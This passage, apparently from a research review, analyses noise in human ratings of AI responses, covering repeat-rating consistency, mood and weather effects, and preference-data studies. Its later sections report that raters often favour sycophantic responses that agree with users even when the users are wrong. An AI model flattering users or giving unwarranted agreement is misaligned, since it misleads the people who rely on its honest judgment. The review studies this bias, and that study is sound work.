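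A possible explanation is in an appendix, where the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. An average gap of 23.7 points would be plausible in that larger pool, which also fits the paper's statement that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. The pool probably consists mostly of different models' responses to the same prompt, which PRISM users often scored side by side. People are supposed to score such responses differently, so neither the 23.7 points nor the 56% measures occasion noise.

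The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that the prompts in three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, and that in each of the other four pairs one prompt is more harmful. About two-thirds of the 240 inconsistent cases came from those four pairs, where different scores may be correct, so the three equivalent pairs are more informative about how consistent a rater is.

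| What both prompts ask about | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

On the security flaws question, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the average moved by only one point because the changes canceled out, as we would expect from occasion noise. On the reactor question, the average dropped by 15 points. One version mentioned "ignoring alarms", which may have sounded worse to many people, so part of the change is a systematic effect of the wording. Raters had little room for inconsistency on the Goldman Sachs question because almost everyone considered it harmless.

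Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also biases the average. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts, and it doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm would therefore count as consistent, while one who separates mild requests from serious ones would count as inconsistent. The 13-point difference may reflect how strict the raters were, and it doesn't show that occasion noise lowers harm ratings.

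### What the task and the delay change

Raters were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity in one round, then similarity of meaning and of form in a second round a day later. In each round, every person saw three pairs twice, with the two responses swapped the second time and at least 12 other items in between.

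| Judgment | Exactly the same score | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No score changed by more than one point. The study is as small as the three-day retest, but several things could explain why their results differ.

People may have remembered their answers. Twelve items take only a few minutes, and someone who recalls giving a 4 may give it again without thinking much. Swapping the responses makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. People probably remember less after three days.

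Judging similarity is also a different task from choosing a favorite. Raters can judge similarity by comparing the two texts. To choose a favorite, they must also decide how much they care about length, accuracy or a personal touch, and these priorities can change from day to day even if they read the responses the same way.

The two studies also count changes differently. The similarity raters look very stable because all their scores stayed within one point, such as a move from 3 to 4. A preference label has only two values, so a small change of opinion near the midpoint reverses it. Raters repeated their exact similarity scores 67% to 79% of the time, which seems much closer to the 68% for preferences. But a five-point scale offers more ways to differ, so equal percentages would still imply steadier judgments of similarity.

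No length of delay between a rating and its repeat is ideal. If the repeat comes too soon, memory makes people look more consistent than they are. A temporary mood could also last through a short session and affect both ratings, so the test would miss that source of noise. If the repeat comes too late, people's tastes or circumstances may have changed, and the analyst would mistake a lasting change for occasion noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 items between a rating and its repeat for routine checks, and a delay of one to two weeks for research.

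They also recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person to estimate each rater's consistency, but that is only enough to identify extreme cases. For a rater whose true test-retest agreement is 68%, an estimate from 20 preference labels has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it can't reliably distinguish that rater from someone who flips a coin.

### Film ratings and the magic barrier

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like, have studied this problem for decades. They usually measure the gap between two sets of ratings by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight.

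In a 2009 experiment, people rated the same films more than once on a five-star scale. The RMSE between one person's ratings on different occasions ranged from 0.557 to 0.816, depending on the comparison. An RMSE of 0.557 would arise if 31% of the ratings moved by one star and the rest stayed the same, and an RMSE of 0.816 would arise if 67% did.

Both ratings contain occasion noise. If that noise is equally large on both occasions and independent between them, the variance of the difference between the ratings is twice the noise variance of one rating. Dividing the RMSE by √2 then gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars for a single rating.

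This noise limits how accurately any system can predict ratings. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the limit by writing each rating as

rating = the person's expected rating of the film + noise

If a system predicts a value f for someone whose expected rating is μ, its average squared error is

(μ − f)² + variance of the noise

A perfect system would predict μ every time and reduce the first term to zero, but the second would remain. The square root of the average noise variance is therefore the lowest RMSE any system can achieve. Researchers call it the magic barrier. A system that seems to do better on a set of ratings has probably fitted the noise in them and would do worse if the same people rated the films again.

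Said and Bellogín estimated the barrier with a survey on Moviepilot, a German film site with a scale from 0 to 10. In spring 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated, and the researchers compared these with the original ratings. Their formula averages the squared deviations of the two ratings from their mean. With only two ratings, this gives half the true noise variance on average, because the noise also shifts the mean, so the resulting barrier is about 29% too low. Some of the original ratings may have been old, though, and the method counts any lasting change of taste as noise, which makes the estimate too high.

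Users whose ratings varied little within a film genre also tended to change their ratings less when asked again (a rank correlation of about 0.40). This may partly reflect how they used the scale, because someone who gives nearly every film a 7 will look consistent on both measures even if their opinions aren't especially stable.

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% of them always gave the same answer, about half used two different answers, and 15% used three or more. The researchers calculated the errors of three hypothetical recommender systems for each round of ratings. The ranking of the systems changed between rounds, although the same users rated the same trailers.

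The barrier is itself uncertain because researchers estimate it from noisy ratings. Jasberg and Sizov calculate that its standard deviation is about σ/√(2N) when each of N ratings has noise with standard deviation σ. For σ = 0.5 stars, this is 0.035 stars with 100 ratings and 0.0035 with 10,000. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the estimate of the noise more precise but doesn't reduce the noise in each rating.

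Repeated ratings can also improve predictions. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again, used the new ratings to remove noise from the dataset, and found that recommendations became considerably more accurate. They also studied the benefit of repeating only some of the ratings, since users are reluctant to rate everything twice.

For estimating a population average, though, a second rater is more useful than a second rating from the same person. In the bakery example, the variance was 40 for taste and 10 for occasion noise. The average of two ratings from one person would have a variance of 40 + 10/2 = 45. With two different people, the variance would be 50/2 = 25, because differences in taste would also partly cancel.

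Preference labels have a similar barrier, but it is easy to underestimate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a reward model that predicted people's strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, and describes this as approaching the test-retest agreement of 73.9%. A perfect model could exceed 73.9%. If a person picks response A 85% of the time, two of their answers match only about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 85% of the time. The match rate is lower because both answers contain noise, whereas the model's prediction doesn't.

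More generally, if a is the test-retest agreement, the highest possible accuracy lies between a and ½ + √((a − ½)/2). It equals a when people are completely certain about some pairs and completely undecided about the rest, and it reaches the upper bound when every pair is equally uncertain. For 73.9% agreement, the range is 74% to 85%, so the reward model may have been up to 12 points below the highest possible accuracy.

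### How much disagreement between people is occasion noise

Suppose that rater i picks response A with probability q_i, and that p is the average of these probabilities over all raters. The variance of a label on that pair of responses then splits into two parts:

p(1−p) = average of q_i(1−q_i) + variance of q_i

The first part is occasion noise and the second is stable taste. Disagreement is twice the label variance, so if the same people judge the same pairs twice,

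share due to occasion noise = (1 − test-retest agreement) / (1 − inter-rater agreement)

Suppose half of all raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time. Then 70% of labels favor A, and two different raters disagree 42% of the time. A rater who judges the same pair twice gives different answers 18% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, for an average of 34%. This occasion noise therefore accounts for 34/42, or 81%, of the disagreement between raters, even though the two groups have quite different tastes.

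This calculation can give impossible results when the two rates come from different datasets. In the three-day retest, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, while the contractors who made InstructGPT's training data disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second would attribute 117% of the disagreement to occasion noise and leave a negative share for taste.

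Ties explain part of this problem, because the retest apparently counted a move to "about the same" as a change. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who relabeled HH-RLHF pairs, could also decline to choose, so their results allow a fairer comparison. When one student preferred a response, the other chose the same one about 62% of the time. On this comparison, people disagree with each other about 38% of the time and with themselves 32% of the time, so occasion noise would account for roughly 85% of the disagreement between people.

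If we instead leave out ties, the students agreed 72% of the time, and the retest figure might be about 83%. The share would then be 17/28, or about 60%. Both estimates depend on a retest of only ten people, so sampling error alone could move either by tens of percentage points.

Even with the same treatment of ties, the datasets differ in other ways. People in the retest judged answers to their own questions, partly based on their own memories, while the students read strangers' conversations. The researchers chose the retest pairs because the responses differed substantially, whereas other datasets contain many close pairs. Some developers also screen their raters or remove disputed labels. Any of these differences could change the agreement rate by as much as the gap between how often one person repeats a judgment and how often two people agree.

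The similarity ratings can be used to estimate, within one study, how much of the disagreement between people is occasion noise. For numerical scores, this share is the average squared gap between one person's two scores divided by the average squared gap between two people's scores. On overall similarity, 8 of the 24 repeated scores moved by one point and the rest stayed the same, so the average squared gap was 0.33. Qiu and colleagues found that different people's scores were at least two points apart in 21.9% of comparisons, which alone adds at least 4 × 0.219 = 0.88 to the average squared gap between people. Occasion noise therefore accounts for at most 38% of the disagreement on overall similarity and, by the same calculation, at most 39% on form and 28% on meaning.

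These limits are approximate because each is based on only 24 repeats. They may also be too low for ratings made days apart, since people could have remembered their first answers. For preferences between AI responses, the evidence tentatively suggests that more than half of the disagreement is occasion noise. Measuring that share properly would require several people to judge the same pairs twice, about a week apart, under the same rule for ties.

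Comparing the same people's labels before and after they use an assistant cancels their stable tastes but not occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another. Compared with using different people, this design needs far fewer labels if taste causes most of the disagreement. If occasion noise causes 85% of it, the design reduces the variance of the estimated shift by only 15%.

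## How far a change of mood moves a rating

People rate hotels about a tenth of a point lower when it rains, according to the best field study. Early experiments suggested that mood affects judgments much more, but larger surveys have not confirmed the most famous result. A good mood is more likely to raise a thumbs-up rating than to change which of two responses a person prefers. No published experiment seems to have changed users' moods and then measured how they rated an AI assistant.

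### Mistaking a mood for a reaction

People judge many things by how they feel about them, usually without noticing that they do. The feeling may have another cause, such as a good night's sleep, but they mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, look back on the two experiments they used to first test this idea in 1983.

In one experiment, held in a small, dark, soundproof room, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, then rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. The researchers told some students that the room had made earlier visitors tense and depressed, told others that it had made visitors elated, and told the rest nothing. Students generally reported more satisfaction after recalling a happy event than a sad one. But according to the original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and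 judgments of well-being*, the effect of a sad mood disappeared when students could blame the room for their mood.

Under a rival theory, a bad mood lowers satisfaction by bringing bad memories to mind. The students who blamed the room for their mood had also just recalled a bad memory, but it had little effect on their answers. Schwarz and Clore concluded that students had used the feeling itself as evidence of how satisfied they were, and ignored it once it seemed irrelevant.

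Giving happy students another explanation for their mood made no difference to their ratings, perhaps because people look for the causes of bad moods more than good ones. If so, users of an AI assistant would be less likely to discount a good mood it caused than a bad one.

Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from emotions. An emotion such as anger is about something in particular, so people are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. It may influence unrelated judgments more once it has faded into a general mood. If the assistant praises a user's business plan, the user knows at first why they are pleased, but an hour later they may simply be in a good mood.

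Mood can also push a judgment the other way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people in a pleasant room reported being more satisfied with life but less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it looked worse by comparison. In another experiment, people judged funny film clips to be better after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. An effusive reply from an assistant could likewise make the next, plainer reply seem worse.

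### The 1983 weather study and larger surveys

In their other experiment, Schwarz and Clore had an interviewer phone 84 University of Illinois students and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. She called on the first two sunny days of spring or on rainy days during a long gray spell. When she didn't mention the weather, answers on a 1-to-10 scale averaged 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. When she drew attention to the weather, rain no longer lowered the answers.

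The difference of 1.71 points is about one standard deviation, which Simonsohn (2015, *Rain & Happiness*) calculated as 1.69 from the published statistics. It is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. The interviewer used three different openings in each kind of weather, so the students fell into six groups of about 14. Groups that small make the difference very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3 points.

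Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched 96,472 answers from an Australian survey to local weather records. The survey covers the same people each year, so the researchers could compare each person's answers in different weather. One standard deviation more sunshine raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.008 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, satisfaction would differ by only 0.07 points between the darkest and brightest days in the data. Rainfall had no detectable effect. For comparison, separating from a partner lowered satisfaction by 0.40 points.

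Simonsohn also cites a study by Lucas and Lawless of about a million Americans, which found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. However, *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites German research in which people reported more satisfaction on sunny days.

Sun, Xiang and Jiang (2024), in *The temperature effect on perceived income*, found that temperature affected answers even to a factual question. Using 43,688 answers from a Chinese survey, they estimate that people interviewed on a hot day reported 581 yuan less income for the previous year than people interviewed on a cool day (the average was about 9,500 yuan). The temperature on the day before or after the interview made no difference. They attribute the effect to mood, because heat also made people more upset but didn't stop them from completing the questionnaire.

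The surveys make an effect as large as 1.7 points very unlikely in ordinary weather. They are a weaker test of whether mood affects judgments, because the result depends on two steps:

effect of rain on a rating = effect of rain on mood × effect of mood on the rating

Suppose rain lowers mood by 0.05 standard deviations, and a change of one standard deviation in mood moves a rating by 0.3 standard deviations. Rain would then move the rating by only 0.015 standard deviations, even though mood has a considerable effect on ratings. Schwarz similarly objected to Simonsohn that the large surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't refute the theory.

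Rain seems to have little effect on mood. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* that rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook posts. Yarkoni (2015) puts the change at about 1% fewer positive posts and 1% more negative ones in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, and knows of no large study that found a much bigger effect.

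Studies that measure mood directly find a clearer connection with judgments. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which people judged events that matched their mood to be more likely. Happy people, for example, expected better weather. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* asked people about their feelings repeatedly in daily life and found that satisfaction followed current feelings. But these are correlations between naturally occurring moods and judgments, so a third factor such as good health or a cheerful temperament could influence both.

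Feddersen and colleagues give reason to expect smaller effects on ratings of AI responses. They found that weather had almost no effect on answers to nine narrower questions, such as how satisfied people were with their job, home or health. The effect on life satisfaction also shrank as people took part in more rounds of the survey. The researchers suggest that people rely on mood when a question is hard to answer. Rating one AI response is a fairly narrow judgment, and paid annotators get plenty of practice. Mood may affect ratings more for an open-ended creative request than for a question with a correct answer.

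### Hotel reviews on rainy days

Hotel reviews resemble ratings of an AI assistant more than life-satisfaction ratings do, because reviewers judge a specific service and choose whether to leave a review. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (Brandes and Dover, 2022) combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records for each guest's home and hotel. The data cover 3 million bookings and about 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works.

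Brandes and Dover compared hotel reviews that guests wrote at home on rainy days with those written on dry days. Rain at home, days after a stay, cannot have changed the hotel. Yet rainy-day ratings were 0.1 points lower, and there were 6.5% more of them. The drop equals 59% of the difference in average rating between four- and five-star hotels, so that difference was only about 0.17 points.

The effect in standard deviations depends on how widely the ratings vary. The drop would be 0.10 standard deviations if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, or 0.05 if it were 2 points. Both figures are several times the Australian estimate for sunshine, but far below the effect of one standard deviation in the 1983 study.

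Part of the drop may reflect who writes. Suppose that for every 100 people who would have reviewed anyway, rain brings in 6.5 more, and that it changes nobody's opinion. The average after adding them is lower by

(6.5 / 106.5) × (how far the extra reviewers score below the others)

The extra reviewers would have to score about 1.6 points below everyone else to produce a drop of 0.1, and 1.6 points is almost ten times the gap between four- and five-star hotels. If they scored 0.5 points lower, they would account for only 0.03 of that drop.

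This calculation suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the drop is a real change in scores. The 6.5% is a net increase. Rain might lead some contented guests to put off writing and a larger number of disappointed ones to write, and the mix of reviewers would then change more than the total suggests. This was less of a problem in the Australian survey because interviewers approached a fixed group of people and the analysis compared each person with themselves. That may be one reason it found a smaller effect.

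Brandes and Dover attribute the lower scores to mood and the extra reviews to people having more free time on rainy days. In almost 300,000 review texts, they found that rainy-day reviews were less positive but longer and more detailed. But they had to infer the reviewers' moods because, as *Do Online Reviews Truly Represent the Writer's Experience?* (2024) explains, they couldn't ask hundreds of thousands of people why they wrote what they did.

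Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *How rainy-day blues affect customers’ evaluation behavior*, used hourly weather records and reviews from a booking site. They also found lower ratings while it was raining, but people put less effort into the text, so the two studies disagree on whether rain gives people time to write more. Rain lowered ratings less when the stay had been good, so mood may matter less to people who have a clear favorable opinion.

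### How far text changes a reader's mood

An assistant would have to change a user's mood mainly through text. The largest experiment on this ran on Facebook in January 2012 with 689,003 users. For a week, Facebook hid some of the positive posts in one group's news feeds and some of the negative posts in another's. It compared each group with other users whose feeds had posts hidden at random.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Seeing fewer negative posts reduced the use of negative words by a similarly small amount.

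These figures describe the words people used, which are an imperfect guide to how they felt. Someone may copy the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the feeling, or feel worse and not write about it. Ferrara and Yang (2015) point out in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* that such experiments also raise ethical concerns. They instead observed a random sample of Twitter users without changing what anyone saw.

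A conversation with an assistant could have a stronger effect than a slightly altered news feed, because the assistant responds to the user's situation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the language of both users and a chatbot became more positive as conversations went on. The researchers predicted each message's tone from both sides' earlier messages and found influence in both directions. On positive topics such as gratitude, the user's own earlier tone explained most of what the statistical model could predict, which suggests the chatbot had less influence there. The analysis also can't rule out that the topic drove both sides' tone.

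### Why the rating format matters

A good mood that adds the same amount to every response's score raises absolute ratings but cancels out of a pairwise comparison. In this example, response A has a score of 0.85 and response B a score of 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a response with score r gets a thumbs-up with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). The table shows an ordinary mood and two invented effects of a good one.

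| Effect of mood on the scores | Thumbs-up for A | Thumbs-up for B | Users who choose A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Raises both by 0.20 | 74.1% | 55.0% | 70.1% |
| Raises A by 0.05 and B by 0.20 | 71.1% | 55.0% | 66.8% |

In the last row, A might be a blunt answer and B a warm, chatty one that appeals more to people in a good mood. The difference between their scores falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and about 3 in 100 users switch from A to B. Mood affects preference labels here because it changes which kind of response people like.

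The cancellation also removes lasting differences between generous and harsh raters. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), that preference labels vary less between annotators than ratings do.

A rater's mood cancels out of a comparison between two responses only if the person judges both in the same mood. It doesn't cancel if a developer builds a pair from a response that a user rated on a cheerful Monday and another that the user rated on a gloomy Tuesday. The limits of a rating scale can also change the gap between two scores. On a scale that stops at 100, a lift of 5 points turns scores of 97 and 92 into 100 and 97, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.

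A good mood might also make people less careful. If it shrank every difference in score by a fifth, the 0.85 lead would become 0.68, and 66.4% of users would choose A. On this pair alone, the result would look almost the same as if users had started to like warm answers more. With many pairs, an analyst could tell the two effects apart, because carelessness moves every result toward 50%, while a stronger taste for warm answers raises their share even where they were already ahead.

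The weather studies suggest how large a shift to expect in absolute ratings. Suppose users' opinions follow a bell curve and half of them are favorable enough to give a thumbs-up. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations, the higher of the two figures for hotels, would raise the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 54%. A shift of 0.008, the Australian figure for sunshine, would raise it to 50.3%. Neither figure applies directly to preference labels, because raters compare two responses and any part of the shift that affects both equally would cancel out.

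### Mood and ratings of AI responses

The most direct evidence comes from a chatbot for casual conversation that predates current assistants. *Tartan* (2018) recorded what users said about their mood and compared it with their ratings of the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5, users in a great mood gave ratings over 1.4 points higher than unhappy users. Ratings were also 0.33 points higher for each step up in the measured positivity of what users said.

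The 1.4 points probably overstate the effect of mood. The researchers suggest that an unhappy user may need a very different conversation from a happy one, so the chatbot may have served unhappy users worse. Temperament could matter too. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people gave AI conversations higher ratings, and such people may also be more likely to say that they feel great. The link with positive language is even harder to interpret, because a good conversation can improve both a user's language and their rating.

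*Viola* (2021), from another chatbot team, found no such link. It compared users' ratings with software estimates of how satisfied, energetic and positive the users sounded, and none of the estimates correlated with the ratings. The result was the same when the team used the highest and lowest estimates in each conversation or only the last few turns. This doesn't contradict the Tartan result outright, because software estimates of tone of voice are a noisier measure of mood than users' own reports.

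Even if mood accounted for all of the 1.4 points, its effect on an average could be small. An assistant that changed the mood of one user in a hundred from unhappy to great would raise the average rating by 0.014 points.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect on preference labels either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that annotators under psychological strain prefer validating responses, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs direct evidence from raters or controlled experiments. To test the effect of mood, an experiment could randomly assign users to tasks, unrelated to the assistant, that induce a good or neutral mood, then have everyone rate the same responses singly and in pairs. If a good mood improves users' opinions of all responses equally, the single ratings would rise but the choices within pairs would stay the same.

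## How far confirming or changing a belief moves a rating

People rate an AI assistant about a third of a standard deviation higher when it takes their side in a personal conflict than when it tells them they were wrong. In preference datasets, when one response is more agreeable than the other, it wins about 52% to 59% of the time. Researchers know much less about whether an assistant that changes a user's beliefs also changes how the user rates later responses.

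A belief can affect a rating in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a user is thinking of opening a bakery.

- Confirmation: the user already believes that most small businesses succeed, and rates a response more highly because it agrees.
- Persuasion: the user has no firm view, and a response convinces them of a wrong answer, which they then approve because it seems right.
- Carry-over: a response convinces the user on Monday that most small businesses succeed, and on Friday they rate a different response more highly because it fits this new belief.

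Only persuasion and carry-over involve a change of belief, so only they can produce a rating shift. Confirmation depends on a belief the user already had, so it is part of stable taste. But carry-over depends on confirmation, because changing a belief affects later ratings only if people favor responses that match their beliefs.

Confirmation has the most evidence, including several randomized experiments. The main experiment on persuasion has drawn serious criticism, and the evidence on carry-over is indirect.

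### Experiments with agreeable assistants

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The conflicts were fairly mild, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that treated their behavior as reasonable and justified, or to one that treated it as unreasonable and unjustified. Both assistants had instructions to stay polite and empathic.

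On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the agreeing assistant's responses 0.46 points higher (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). The interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the ratings, so the effect is about 0.33 standard deviations. If half of users would otherwise give a thumbs-up, a shift of that size would raise the rate to about 63%. The equivalent figure for hotel reviews on rainy days was at most 54%.

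Adjusting for the type of conflict and participants' traits gives a coefficient of 0.375 with a standard error of 0.093, or about 0.27 standard deviations. Because assignment was random, the adjustment should mainly correct for chance differences between the two groups. But the researchers measured one of the traits, attitude toward AI, after the conversation. If the agreeing assistant improved that attitude, the adjustment removes part of the effect. The estimate of 0.46 is therefore safer, since it comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance.

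Both figures compare agreement with disagreement, so part of the difference may be a penalty for criticism rather than a reward for support.

In another experiment by the same team, 804 people each read one of four posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four cases. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI response that either supported the poster or agreed with Reddit users. GPT-4o wrote the supportive responses, then rewrote them to give the opposite verdict in the same style, which should keep other differences small.

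When both versions had a machine-like style, participants rated the supportive response 0.64 points higher (0.30 to 0.97). With a warm, casual style, the estimates imply a difference of only about 0.22 points, perhaps because friendliness makes criticism easier to take, though the contrast between the styles could also be due to chance. Averaged over both styles, the difference was 0.42 points, close to the result from live conversations.

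A neutral assistant is a better baseline for measuring what agreement adds. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabeled assistants in random order, for three turns each: one that supported their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% (50% to 59%) chose the one that supported their views, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

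The published test statistic implies that the other two assistants received 125 and 102 votes, against 273 for the sycophantic one. If the Bradley-Terry model of choices between two options also holds for choices among three, the sycophantic assistant would beat the other two in 69% and 73% of direct comparisons.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. In another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on understanding and care, and 0.73 higher on validation. It scored only 0.07 higher on practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

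The size of the effect therefore depends on what people are asked to rate. A thumbs-up, like a heart in Meta's chatbot, may reflect how the conversation felt as well as the quality of the advice. All of these experiments involved personal advice, where people often have a stake in the answer, so the effect may be smaller for other questions, such as one about spreadsheets.

### Agreement in preference datasets

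Preference datasets cover many more topics, but nobody assigned the agreeable responses at random. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an influential early attempt to measure what such data reward. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

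P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. If the responses differ on only one feature, with a weight of 0.24, the probability of choosing the response that has more of it is 56%.

That was close to the largest effect the researchers found for any single feature, which was a shift of roughly 6 points in the probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful responses. On new pairs, the regression correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

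The regression didn't distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta that used data from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. An AI grader looked for claims in the user's messages, judged whether each was valid, and scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it).

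The researchers report a gap, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. Many pairs were ties, in which both responses had the same score. Leaving them out gives a win rate:

win rate = more agreeable / (more agreeable + less agreeable)

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Win rate without ties |
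|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52.5% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have almost the same win rate, but their gaps differ because ties are more common in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment has more ties and a weaker preference. Its 32,891 pairs all come from 10,964 choices among four responses, so its figures are less certain than they would be with 32,891 independent pairs.

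The researchers also note that the chosen response in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. It is hard to tell how strongly this counts against a preference for agreement without knowing how often one response was more agreeable than the other three. If that happened in a fifth of the sets, random choice would produce 5%.

Two other AI graders also found positive gaps in all three datasets, although the win rate for Community Alignment ranged from 51.6% to 56.0% depending on the grader. Any two graders gave the same verdict on a pair (A more agreeable, B more agreeable, or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Random mistakes by a grader pull the win rate toward 50%, so raters' real preference for agreeable responses may be stronger than the table shows.

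### Whether the user was right

Raters should prefer a response that agrees with a correct claim, and agreeing with one isn't sycophancy. The gaps below show how the preference for agreement varied with the user's claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
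| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They argue that this weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. Their account mostly fits HH-RLHF but fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest gap there is for invalid moral claims.

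Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers included any category with more than 100 pairs, and a gap based on 100 pairs, half of them ties, has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The gaps also depend on how often the two responses differ. Among American raters in Community Alignment, the gap was +3.4% for valid factual claims and +10.1% for invalid ones, mostly because 80% of the pairs about valid claims were ties, compared with 52% of those about invalid claims. Valid claims presumably produced more ties because most responses accept a true statement. Without ties, the win rates were similar, at 58.7% and 60.4%, so the larger gap doesn't show that these raters liked agreement more when the user was wrong.

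Ties also obscure the most direct test of sycophancy. The researchers flagged responses that agreed when they should have corrected or challenged the user. Preferred responses had this fault only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But at least 80% of pairs were ties, in which both responses had the fault or neither did. When exactly one had it, raters chose the faulty response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

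In HH-RLHF, raters favored unwarranted agreement about as strongly as agreement in general. This is less reassuring than a 2.3-point difference suggests. In Community Alignment, raters showed no preference, although a developer would want them to prefer the response without unwarranted agreement.

Raters reacted more clearly to unwarranted disagreement. When exactly one response disputed a valid claim, raters chose it about 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. A model trained on such data could learn to avoid contradicting people, even if raters only minded when the contradiction was wrong.

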